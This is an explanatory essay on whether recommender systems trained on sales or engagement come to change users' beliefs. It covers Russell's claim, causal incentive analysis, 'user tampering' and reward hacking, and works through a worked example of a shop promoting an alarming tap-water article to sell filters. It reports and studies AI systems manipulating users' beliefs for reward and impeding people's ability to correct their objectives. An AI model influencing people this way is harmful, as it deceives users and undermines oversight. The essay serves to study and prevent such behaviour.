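# Whether AI systems trained to maximise sales, advertising revenue or engagement change what people believe

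## The claim and the terms it uses

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items (posts, videos, products, adverts) that a user sees. Online shops, news sites, streaming services and social networks all use them. Consider a shop that sells household goods, including water filters, and whose recommender learns only from sales. People who think their tap water is unsafe buy more filters than people who trust it. If a certain mix of products, reviews and book titles makes customers more worried about their water, that mix will sell more filters, and the recommender may learn to show it more often. Customers would then hold a belief partly because it was profitable, although no employee had planned it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes much the same possibility for online shops, in which a system learns to raise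 sales by shifting users' preferences in ways that harm them, without anyone intending it.

An AI system may change what people believe without increasing sales, advertising revenue or engagement. Even if its influence does increase one of these, that may not be why the system came to behave as it does. The claim holds in full only where training, or the company's choice between versions, favoured the system because its influence had this effect.

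### How a recommender system works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design whose features many commercial recommenders share. The group that wrote it includes staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. After moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, a fast first stage cuts the pool, which may run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A second stage predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as how likely they are to click, buy or reply. It combines these predictions into one score, often with other signals such as the credibility of the source, and the highest-scoring items go on the page. Many systems then adjust the selection for variety, so that the user does not see too many similar items in a row.

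The predictions come from records of what people did before. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, takes its wording of the underlying question from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan: how did similar users engage with similar posts? Most of the records are of behaviour, since few users rate what they see. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), platforms train their systems on purchases, viewing time and searches, and the same procedure of scoring and sorting produces both a shop's product suggestions and a social network's feed.

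The system then records each response and uses it in the next round of training. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a system on an image-sharing site that cut billions of images to about 1,000 candidates and ranked them by how likely the user was to save them. It also stored which results had drawn engagement for a given image. This raised engagement significantly but created feedback loops, because images the system had already shown often had more chances to collect responses. Such a loop can run without any change in users' minds. If users do change, the next version of the system is trained on responses that reflect the change.

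Sales, saves and clicks are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. On social networks the usual proxy is engagement, which is recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. *Bridging Systems* (2023) acknowledges that engagement is often an effective guide to what people want, but adds that it can also reward misleading or outrageous material. When a system scores highly but produces a result nobody wanted, the fault is objective misspecification, a gap between the objective it was given and the one its designers intended.

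Proxies also differ in how closely they are tied to revenue. Stray and colleagues note that direct optimisation for revenue or profit is most developed in online shopping. A subscription service depends on people staying, which is harder to optimise for, and an advertising-funded service often uses separate recommenders for content and adverts, each with its own objective. Online shopping is therefore the clearest case for the argument. A social feed is less directly tied to sales, so a changed belief can raise profit only through clicks or time on the site.

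A good deal also depends on how far ahead the training looks. A short-horizon system learns from the payoff of the present choice only. A long-horizon system learns from payoffs summed over later visits, usually by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If *r*ₜ is the payoff at visit *t*, a short-horizon system maximises the expected value of *r*ₜ, and a long-horizon system maximises the expected value of

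*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop can show a customer either a kettle, which earns an average of £1.00 per showing, or a book about contaminants in tap water, which earns £0.40. The book also worries some of the people who see it into buying water filters, which adds an average of £0.10 per customer at each of the next ten visits. With γ set at 1, the kettle is worth £1.00 and the book £1.40, so a long-horizon system shows the book, while a short-horizon system shows the kettle. If the worry added only £0.05 per visit, the book would be worth £0.90 and both systems would show the kettle.

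This is why *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* lists shorter horizons among the possible remedies. But a short-horizon system will still spread the worry if the book is what sells best today. Staff can also lengthen the horizon themselves, for instance by running two versions of a short-horizon system for three months and keeping the one that sold more.

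### Belief, preference and behaviour

A belief is what a person takes to be true, for example that the tap water is unsafe. A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher, such as filtered water over tap water. Behaviour is what the person does, such as clicking, buying or scrolling past. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes belief from preference in a similar way, separating mental states about how the world is from mental states about how it ought to be. It defines preference widely, to include any process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something.

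Many papers on recommenders use "preference" for whatever drives a user's choices, which can hide a change of belief. For example, a customer who starts buying water filters may want safe water as much as before but trust her tap water less.

A change in clicks does not by itself show that beliefs have changed. If the shop moves its water filters to the top of the page, it will probably sell more of them, even if nobody thinks about the water. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes the general point that behaviour depends on the choices available to a user at the time. Viewing time is also weak evidence of belief. Stray and colleagues report that it can vary with whether an item was the first the user opened from a list, and slow reading can be mistaken for interest. People also click on things because they disbelieve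 them. Finding out whether beliefs have changed requires asking people what they believe, preferably before and after they use the system, and comparing them with people who saw something different. Even then, the answers depend on people's honesty and the wording of the question.

Behaviour can also change what people think, and Franklin and colleagues treat the influence as running both ways. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered the preferences that participants had just recorded. Many participants then shifted their views to match the false record. Repeated clicking might therefore be an early stage of a real change of mind, although the clicks cannot show that the change took place. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system may score well because it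 serves its users well, or because it has altered them so that they are easier to serve.

### Russell's claim

The idea that a recommender might increase profit by changing its users was in print by January 2017. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) treated the choice of content on a social network as a reinforcement learning problem, with total time on the site as a possible proxy for advertising profit. It compared the system to a bar owner, who can ask customers to buy more drinks, put up adverts of people enjoying drinks, or hand out free salty snacks that make customers thirsty. The paper argued that a trained system could find equivalents of the salty snacks. It might advertise energy drinks to a tired student and, over a longer horizon, disturb the student's sleep. It might sell dating-site memberships by encouraging a group of friends to talk in a way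 that leaves one of them out.

These examples concern tiredness and loneliness, which are neither beliefs nor preferences, and the paper offers them as possibilities. Its one real case involves people rather than AI systems. During the 2016 United States election, companies found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories drew the most clicks.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known statement of the claim two years later in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers systems that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argues that such systems do this by changing what users prefer, rather than just showing them what they already like to click on: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The more predictable users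 are, the more easily a system can choose items they will click on, and Russell says people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he acknowledges that people also contributed. His argument combines claims about incentives, about what existing systems do and about politics, and each needs its own support.

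The claim about incentives is that a system can score higher by changing its users. This is true only if the system's choices can change people, the change raises later clicks, and the training counts those later clicks. The book defines the objective as the probability of a click on the item now on the screen, which does not by itself meet the last condition. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, explicitly states that systems trained over a long horizon have a direct incentive to shift preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. "Easier to satisfy" describes this better than "more predictable", because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing.

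Whether existing systems have already learned to do this is a factual question that reasoning about incentives cannot settle. Russell was more guarded in an interview that the World Economic Forum (2022) published. Asked how AI drives polarisation, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies hold the records that would settle it. He called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive. He went on to say that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He also described a system that learns to maximise the rate of clicking over time, a long horizon that the book's wording leaves out.

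The political claim depends on the most assumptions. It requires that people with extreme views click more predictably, which is an empirical matter, though the passage supports it with a joke about how hard it is to imagine what die-hard centrists would click on. It also requires the effect on individuals to be large enough to show in elections and alliances, which many other things influence. Evidence against the political claim would not refute the other two.

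*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a short blog post by Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), was an early sceptical reply. He thought a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people to make them more predictable, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. He argued that changing people in this way is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise. The gain would also be small compared with that from the much simpler policy of showing people what they are already likely to click on.

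In the shop example, the simpler policy can do better. Choosing the book over the kettle gives up £0.60 today, so causing the worry is profitable only if it brings in more than £0.06 at each of the ten later visits. Noise seems a weaker obstacle for a large company. One customer's purchases are not enough to tell whether the book made a difference, but a platform with millions of customers can average over them. The training method must still credit a sale in May to a page the customer saw in March.

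Freitas-Groff also distinguished new information from new preferences. A user who discovers a video channel through a recommendation may watch many more of its videos, and a system can profit by arranging such discoveries, without any change in the user's tastes. This is a fair reply to the claim that these systems change preferences, but a weaker reply to the claim that they change beliefs, because beliefs respond to information. A system can pass on a false alarm about tap water to a customer just as it can recommend a good channel.

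Much of the disagreement, then, is over facts: how easily people change, how much the change is worth, and what companies actually train their systems to maximise. Outsiders have had to look for indirect signs. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), for instance, examines whether Amazon's book recommendations made it harder over the years for customers to change their preferences. It measures "barrier-to-exit", the effort a user must make to show the system that a preference has changed. This describes how the recommender responds to customers but does not show what they think.

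### Three routes from sales to beliefs

Beliefs among a service's users can shift by three routes, and a survey of those users might return the same figures for each.

Influence is a means to a system's objective when the change in belief itself increases what the system is trained to maximise. Optimisation then favours causing that change. For example, customers who worry about their water buy more filters, so a system optimising for long-term sales does better when they are worried.

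Influence is a by-product when choices that raise the objective for some other reason happen to change a belief. For example, a bookshop's recommender promotes a popular diet book because many people buy it, and some of those people become convinced that bread is bad for them. The shop makes money from the sale, but it gains nothing from the new belief unless that belief leads them to buy something more. In the interview, Russell uses "by-product" differently, to mean an effect that the companies did not intend. An unintended effect can still be a means if training favoured it because it raised the objective.

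A belief can become more common among a site's users without anyone changing their mind, because the audience can change. Suppose a video site fills its front page with astrology because it holds attention. If sceptics leave and enthusiasts join, a poll of the site's users will show more belief in astrology than a year earlier. Researchers can rule out this explanation by following the same individuals over time.

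It is harder to tell whether a change in belief is a means or a by-product. A useful test is to ask whether the system would make the same choice if the belief stayed the same. The long-horizon shop would go back to showing the kettle if the book about contaminants worried nobody, so the worry is a means, whereas the bookshop would recommend the diet book as often as before even if it convinced nobody, so any belief it produces is a by-product. Causal theory has a formal version of this test, which checks whether the belief lies on a path from the system's choice to its reward. The test raises a difficulty for Russell's claim, because extreme political material may well draw clicks on the day it appears. A system that maximised only that day's clicks would then promote it anyway, and some users might grow more extreme as a result, even if their new opinions earned the platform nothing.

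## The causal argument from sales to beliefs

Whether a change of belief is a means or a by-product depends on what causes what. Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems work this out with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from node A to node B means that A directly affects B. A choice node stands for something the system decides, such as which item to show a customer. A state node stands for a fact about the world, such as whether the customer thinks her tap water is unsafe. A reward node stands for a quantity the system maximises, such as sales. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a diagram of repeated visits needs a separate copy of each node for every visit.

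When influence is a means, the diagram contains this path:

choice → belief → purchase

The item on the page changes what the customer believes, and the belief changes whether she buys. When influence is a by-product, the diagram has two separate arrows:

choice → purchase

choice → belief

The item still changes the belief, but the belief does not affect the reward. A realistic diagram of a shop would probably contain all of these arrows, since one page can sell a filter today and also cause a worry that leads to another sale next month.

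The diagram also has to include facts that the system cannot observe. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node for the user's opinions, with an arrow to it from earlier recommendations and an arrow from it to later clicks. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the node covers both beliefs and preferences. In the shop example, the node stands for one belief, that the tap water is unsafe.

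### The path criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) introduced the term "instrumental control incentive". A system has this incentive on a variable X if it can affect its own reward through X. In a diagram with a single choice, this requires a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) from the choice through X to the reward. The belief is on such a path in the first diagram above but not in the second.

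The path has to start at the system's own choice, because the system can't cause many of the events that would raise its reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under an older definition, a chess program had an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program couldn't cause this. Likewise, the shop would sell more filters if chemicals leaked into the reservoir, but no product page can cause a leak.

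Their formal definition compares two averages. Let *U* be the system's total reward when it follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing that earns at least as much on average as any other. Now keep the system's choice as it is, but give X the value *X*ᵈ that it would have had if the system had chosen an alternative, *d*. The system has an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation and some alternative *d* exist for which

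E[*U* with X set to *X*ᵈ] ≠ E[*U*]

where E stands for the average. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the idea by imagining two copies of the system's choice. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If altering the copy that works through X alters the reward, the system has an incentive on X.

Carey and colleagues prove that the path criterion works in both directions. If the diagram has no path from choice through X to reward, no incentive on X can exist, whatever the numbers are. If it has such a path, at least one set of numbers produces the incentive, so an incentive is possible but not guaranteed. The proof of this second part builds a model in which every variable is either 0 or 1 and each variable on the path copies the one before it. In a shop that fit this model, the page would completely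 determine what customers believe, and their beliefs would completely determine whether they buy.

The definition also requires only that the two averages differ, whichever is larger. Suppose an article sells many filters immediately but leaves some readers so suspicious of shops that they buy less afterwards. The shop would earn more if those readers kept their old opinion, so the averages differ and there is an incentive under the definition, even though the change of belief loses the shop money. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a condition. In their terms, a system has an "instrumental goal" to influence a variable in a certain way only if that particular influence raises its expected reward. The influence is a means only if both the definition and this condition are met.

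A system with no instrumental control incentive on a belief can still change it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a broader term, "impact incentive", for a tendency to influence something whether or not the influence helps to earn reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a training objective that leaves out any reward that comes through people's beliefs, but they warn that a system trained on it may still affect those beliefs systematically as a side-effect.

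### Tap water and filters

This example applies the criterion to a shop, using invented figures. The shop must choose whether to show visitors a product listing for a water filter or an alarming article about tap water on their first visit. It shows the listing on all later visits. Of the visitors who see the listing, 2% buy a filter. Only 1% of the article's readers buy one on that visit, but the article convinces 30% of them that their water is unsafe. Convinced customers then buy a filter or a replacement on 5% of their later visits, while everyone else buys on 2%.

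At each later visit, a reader of the article buys an average of 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.029 filters. Over ten visits, the article leads to 0.01 + 9 × 0.029 = 0.271 sales per customer, compared with 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 for the listing alone.

| Visits counted | Sales with the listing every time | Sales with the article first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
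| 10 | 0.200 | 0.271 |

The article lowers sales by 0.01 today and raises them by 0.009 at each later visit, so it increases total sales over three or more visits. If the system gives less weight to later sales, the article still increases the weighted total over ten visits as long as the discount factor γ is above about 0.53.

We can now check the formal definition by keeping the article but giving customers the belief they would have had after seeing the listing. Sales fall from 0.271 to 0.01 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.19, which is less than the listing would have earned. The article therefore leads to more sales than the listing only because it convinces people, so the worry is a means to sales for a system that counts all ten visits.

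For a system that counts only today's visit, the reward node is today's sale. Later purchases still happen but don't count towards the reward, so no causal path leads from the belief to the reward. This system shows the listing. The customers and the article are the same in both cases, so whether the incentive exists depends on what the company counts as reward.

Now suppose the article carries a coupon and 3% of its readers buy immediately. The one-visit system will show it, because 3% is more than 2%, and 30% of readers will become worried about their water, as before. Their worry adds nothing to today's sales, so it is a by-product.

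A system that counts all ten visits also shows the article with the coupon, which leads to 0.03 + 9 × 0.029 = 0.291 sales. If the article convinced nobody, it would lead to 0.03 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.21, still more than the listing's 0.20. By the formal definition the system has an incentive on the belief, because 0.291 differs from 0.21. Yet it would have made the same choice without the effect on beliefs. Everitt and colleagues mention a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which is whether the system would act differently if its choice had no influence on the variable. They note that both tests lead to the same condition on the diagram, but with these numbers the results differ. A company's records could therefore show that a change of belief made money without showing that it was the reason for the choice.

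The criterion strictly covers only a single choice, but a real shop makes a new choice at every visit. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to a series of choices. One is to hold all the other choices fixed, as the example does by showing the listing at every later visit. The other is to treat the system's whole policy as a single choice, but then the incentive cannot be traced to a particular visit.

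### Four links between a sale and a changed policy

The full claim, that a system changes beliefs because doing so pays, requires four things to be true at once:

1. The system's choices change what people believe.
2. The changed beliefs raise the quantity that the system maximises.
3. The training can register that gain and connect it to the choices that caused it.
4. The resulting policy differs from the one the system would otherwise have had, because of that gain.

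The path criterion concerns the causes and the payoff, and does not establish that a system has learned anything. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for the remaining steps. An incentive for some behaviour is "present" to the extent that the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is "pursued" if the system behaves that way.

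Their example is a recommender that gains by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. This changes the audience without changing anyone's mind. The incentive is present if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. It can stay hidden from a short-horizon system, whose training does not take into account how recommendations affect who comes back. An outer layer of training, which compares several copies of the system over a longer period and keeps the best, does take this into account and may reveal the incentive. Even then, the system may not learn to drive users away. Working out which recommendations do so may be too hard, another strategy may raise the score more, or the training may miss this one by chance.

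Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar distinction with two definitions. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal to affect those opinions. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. They state that a system can exploit tampering only if it is learnable, but may never learn to do so even then.

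| What must hold | How it could fail in the shop | Krueger and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices change beliefs | Readers ignore the article | Incentive present, if the next row also holds | Tampering learnable, if the next row also holds |
| Changed beliefs raise the objective | Worried customers buy their filters at a supermarket | Incentive present | Tampering learnable |
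| Training can register the gain | The shop cannot tell which visits come from the same customer | Incentive revealed | Taken largely for granted, since the definitions cover only reinforcement learning |
| The policy differs because of the gain | The coupon would have put the article on the page anyway | Incentive pursued | Tampering exploited |

The terms in the last row are not quite equivalent. As Krueger and colleagues define it, a system pursues an incentive if it does what the incentive favours. The ten-visit system with the coupon does this, because it shows the article and the worry raises its sales. It does not exploit tampering, at least in this choice, because it would have shown the article even if nobody could be convinced. The definition of exploiting is therefore closer to the claim that a system acts as it does because influence raises sales.

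That definition is hard to apply to a real company because it requires a comparison with a world in which recommendations have no effect on people's minds. Researchers can simulate such a world, but no outsider can observe one. Two training runs in the same world may also produce different policies by chance, so researchers would need many runs in each world to show that the influence on people's minds caused the difference. Read literally, the definition would also count a system as exploiting tampering if it learned to avoid an article because the article put customers off.

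### No intention and no model of minds

The argument does not require the system to want anything or to understand people. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as a way to predict a system's behaviour without knowing how it works inside, provided it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Farquhar and colleagues write of systems influencing people "intentionally", but by this they mean that a system influences a variable it has an incentive to influence, whatever kind of program it is.

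The argument also doesn't require the system to have information about what anyone believes. The diagram needs an arrow from the choice to the belief, but not from the belief to a later choice. In the shop example, the system could learn to show the article from records showing that customers who saw it bought more over ten visits than customers who saw the listing. It wouldn't need to represent the idea of unsafe water. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that recommenders built on reinforcement learning generally aren't designed to model users' hidden opinions.

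But what the system learns depends on what its records contain. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, rates each choice by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the situation it leads to. Suppose the shop's record of the second visit does not include whether the customer has read the article. Readers and non-readers then share one estimate of what they will buy later. The article and the listing get the same credit for future sales, and the article rates 0.01 lower because it sells less today. The system therefore does not learn to show the article, even though showing it would increase total sales. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that designs for media recommenders usually record recent clicks, because a system without such information could not plan for later rewards.

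Staff can still find the effect on sales by comparing the two versions of the shop over ten visits. If they keep the version that sells more, they will have selected the article for its effect on customers' beliefs, even if nobody in the company has read it.

The argument also applies to true beliefs. If the local water is contaminated, the article helps its readers, but the path from choice through belief to purchase is the same. Krueger and colleagues similarly would not want a system to protect people's preferences from good arguments or evidence. The path criterion identifies influence that could increase sales, but whether that influence does harm depends on whether the article is accurate and whether the customers needed a filter.

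A diagram can also mislead by leaving out part of the training. Carey and colleagues suggest removing a system's incentive to change a user's opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a model of the user's original opinions. No path then runs from the changed opinions to the reward. They add that the prediction must not include the effect of changing opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) discusses this difficulty. Engineers commonly build such a model from the clicks of past users. If people began to react differently to what they see, the model would change, and so would the system's recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how its content influences people, although the original diagram has no path that would allow this.

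Everitt and colleagues give another example, a common design in which one component chooses actions and a second scores them. The first is rewarded only by the score, so under the single-choice criterion it has no incentive to control the state of the world. But the second learns to predict the real reward, and the first ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world to obtain that reward. So the lack of a path in the diagram is reassuring only if the diagram covers everything that adapts during training.

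### How much the influence is worth

Everitt and colleagues leave the size of a system's influence to future work. The causal path is the same whether a belief accounts for a tenth of a shop's revenue or one sale a year. The size matters because the formal definition concerns optimal policies, and a real system with limited data may never find a small gain.

Most articles do not convince 30% of their readers of anything. In the shop, each convinced customer buys 0.03 more filters per visit, or 0.27 more over the nine visits after the first. The article loses 0.01 sales per customer on the first visit, so it has to convince about 3.7% of its readers to break even over ten visits. The gain also shrinks if beliefs fade. If the article convinces 30% but half of those still worried recover between one visit and the next, the later visits together add only about 0.009 sales per customer, which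 is less than the 0.01 lost at the start. If the worry lasted, the shop would end up 0.071 sales per customer ahead. A worry about tap water also helps every shop that sells filters, so the shop that causes it may receive only part of the benefit.

The strongest available effect could be large even if most effects are weak. Krueger and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and colleagues showing that simple exposure can have some effect, since people who had been exposed to a fake news story judged it more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues call something "stable" if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, and "manipulable" if deliberate actions can easily do so. They compare something that is both to a puzzle box, which survives rough handling but can be taken apart with the right pressure at the right points. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that political beliefs are relatively stable,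 because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. If so, the effect of an average article would be a poor guide to what a system could achieve by searching through millions of them. Whether such a search would find anything much stronger is an empirical question.

Small gains are also hard to detect. In the original example, the two versions of the shop differ by 0.071 sales per customer. If visits are independent, a test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 740 customers in each group. If the article convinces only 4% of readers, just above the break-even point, it adds 0.0008 sales per customer, and the same test needs nearly five million customers in each group. A very large platform could run such a test, but it would need a separate one for each of the many articles it might show.

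Delay makes this worse, because the article is behind after one visit and still very slightly behind after two. A company that stopped its test then would have no reason to keep the article. A longer test gives customers more time to switch devices, leave the site or read about their water elsewhere, and each of these weakens the recorded connection between the article and the sales. Only evidence about deployed systems can show how long companies actually wait before judging a change.

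Finally, the shop may have easier ways to sell filters. This is the main point of Freitas-Groff's objection that showing people what they already like would bring in more than changing them. A better photograph might raise the listing's sales rate from 2% to 3% among customers who are not worried. Showing only the listing would then lead to 0.30 sales over ten visits, more than showing the article first did with the old photograph. But the shop can use both the new photograph and the article, which leads to 0.01 + 9 × (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.334 sales. The article is therefore still worth showing, although it adds less than half as many sales as it did with the old photograph. If the listing could be improved until it sold to 5% of everyone, the worry would add no sales and the shop would have no reason to cause it.

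Competition for space on the page can delay the article without keeping it off the page. Suppose that the shop has a one-off offer that sells to 10% of customers at the first visit. With the old photograph, the offer followed by nine listings leads to an average of 0.28 sales per customer, slightly more than the article's 0.271, so the system shows the offer first. It can then show the article at the second visit, for a total of 0.10 + 0.01 + 8 × 0.029 = 0.342. The article would stay off the page altogether only if the shop had something profitable enough to take its place at every visit.

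## Objective misspecification and whether a better objective would help

When a shop trains its recommender on sales, the objective doesn't mention tap water, but sales depend partly on what customers believe about their water. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an objective that omits some part of the world can still give a system an incentive to control that part, if it affects something the objective counts. A system that gets no credit for accurate beliefs also loses nothing by making them less accurate, so even a tiny gain in sales is enough to favour doing so.

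Whether this is objective misspecification depends on what the company wanted. If a shop owner would be dismayed to learn that her site frightens people about safe water, she gave the system the wrong objective. If she cares only about revenue, the system has the objective she intended, and her interests conflict with her customers'. A better objective can help only if whoever controls the training is willing to use it.

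### How omitted attributes fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute. A designer gives the system a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute lowers another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system increases the proxy step by step towards its maximum.

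If such a system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be a bad outcome, since the floor may be tolerable and the gains may outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives conditions under which people end up worse off. The main condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that give at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. This tends to hold when each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses. Under this condition, optimising the proxy will eventually lower people's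 utility to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, utility starts at 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. If the system continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement quality rise to about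 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and utility drops to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so a company that checked its results early would see both the proxy and utility improve.

In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on this result to argue that the same distortion is inevitable in any AI system whose evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. It also argues that the distortion grows without limit as systems gain more tools, but this claim depends on an assumption that the aspects of quality multiply much faster than anyone can build ways to evaluate them.

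### What the model does and does not imply about beliefs

We can apply the model to the shop by treating the accuracy of customers' beliefs as an omitted attribute. Space on the page is limited, so showing the results of local water tests leaves less room for products. The model predicts that products will crowd out the test results, leaving customers less well informed than they could have been.

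The alarming article is a different case. In the model, lowering an omitted attribute helps only because it frees resources for something else, but in the shop, worry itself leads people to buy filters. The shop would have a reason to cause that worry even if its pages had unlimited space. The model therefore explains why a system might neglect accurate beliefs, but explaining why it might change beliefs to increase sales requires the causal path from the system's choice, through the customer's belief, to the purchase.

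The model also predicts only that omitted attributes fall, but maximising sales can make beliefs more or less accurate. The article, for example, leaves customers better informed if their water really is contaminated. Utility in the model also stays fixed while the world changes, whereas a person who changes her mind may come to want different things. Finally, both theorems concern a system that optimises its proxy as far as possible, and a commercial system may stop well before the point where further optimisation does harm.

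Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the system holds every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting level, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Applied to beliefs, this would prevent customers from learning anything from the site. In the second, people replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that point. This guarantees an improvement if the intervals are short enough, the system wastes no resources, and it does not change the world faster than people can react. If the system may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome.

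They add that the system must not hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy. Influence over beliefs could hinder them without anyone noticing. A customer convinced that her water is unsafe is likely to be grateful for the article, so she will not tell the shop that anything is wrong.

### The same metric under different training

Krueger and colleagues argue that a metric specifies only the ends a system should achieve, while the choice of learning algorithm helps specify the means. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable, and it gets the same score either way. Designers could in theory assign a value to every possible means, but there are far too many. Krueger and colleagues suggest controlling which incentives training can reveal.

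The shop could measure success in filters sold whether it trains on single visits or on ten visits at a time, but only the ten-visit system learns to show the alarming article. In experiments, Krueger and colleagues changed the behaviour of short-horizon systems that had behaved as intended by adding an outer layer of selection, without changing the metric. The shop would be adding such a layer if its staff compared versions over ten visits and kept the best seller. An auditor who inspects only the objective could therefore miss the problem, so the audit would also have to cover how the company compares and replaces versions.

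Their proposed remedy is "context swapping". The company runs many copies of the system, each serving a separate group of users, and moves every copy to a different group at each step. If one copy frightens its group today, another copy is credited with the extra sales tomorrow, so the first gains no advantage when the company compares them. The company needs enough groups that no copy serves the same group twice before the comparison. The method worked in their simplest tests but failed in their simulated news recommender.

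*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI adviser whose user can come to rely on it. A reliant user gives the same answer more approval, so the adviser can gain by cultivating reliance. Capping how much any single message can influence the user may not remove this incentive. Resetting the relationship often enough does, because the adviser no longer has time to gain back what it loses while cultivating reliance. The model has only one repeated choice between two options, so it shows that a cap can fail but not how often real caps would.

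The same reasoning applies to the filters. The article needs three visits to overtake the product listing, so if training treated every customer as new after two visits, the system would have no incentive to show the article.

Shorter horizons can also make matters worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, agree that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and can remove the incentive for other influence that requires giving up reward at first. But it also hides long-term losses. A misleading headline may win a click today and reduce the reader's trust for months, and only a long-horizon system would account for the lost trust. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

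### Why fixes for reward tampering do not transfer

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering, in which a recommender influences its users, as "transition tampering" rather than "reward tampering". Researchers had already proposed several remedies for reward tampering, in which a system raises its reward by interfering with the process that calculates it. A recommender's reward comes from its users' clicks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing a user's mind does not alter the reward function, which is a fixed rule such as one point per click. They treat the user as part of the environment. Her opinions affect what happens after each recommendation, and reinforcement learning represents this with the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state.

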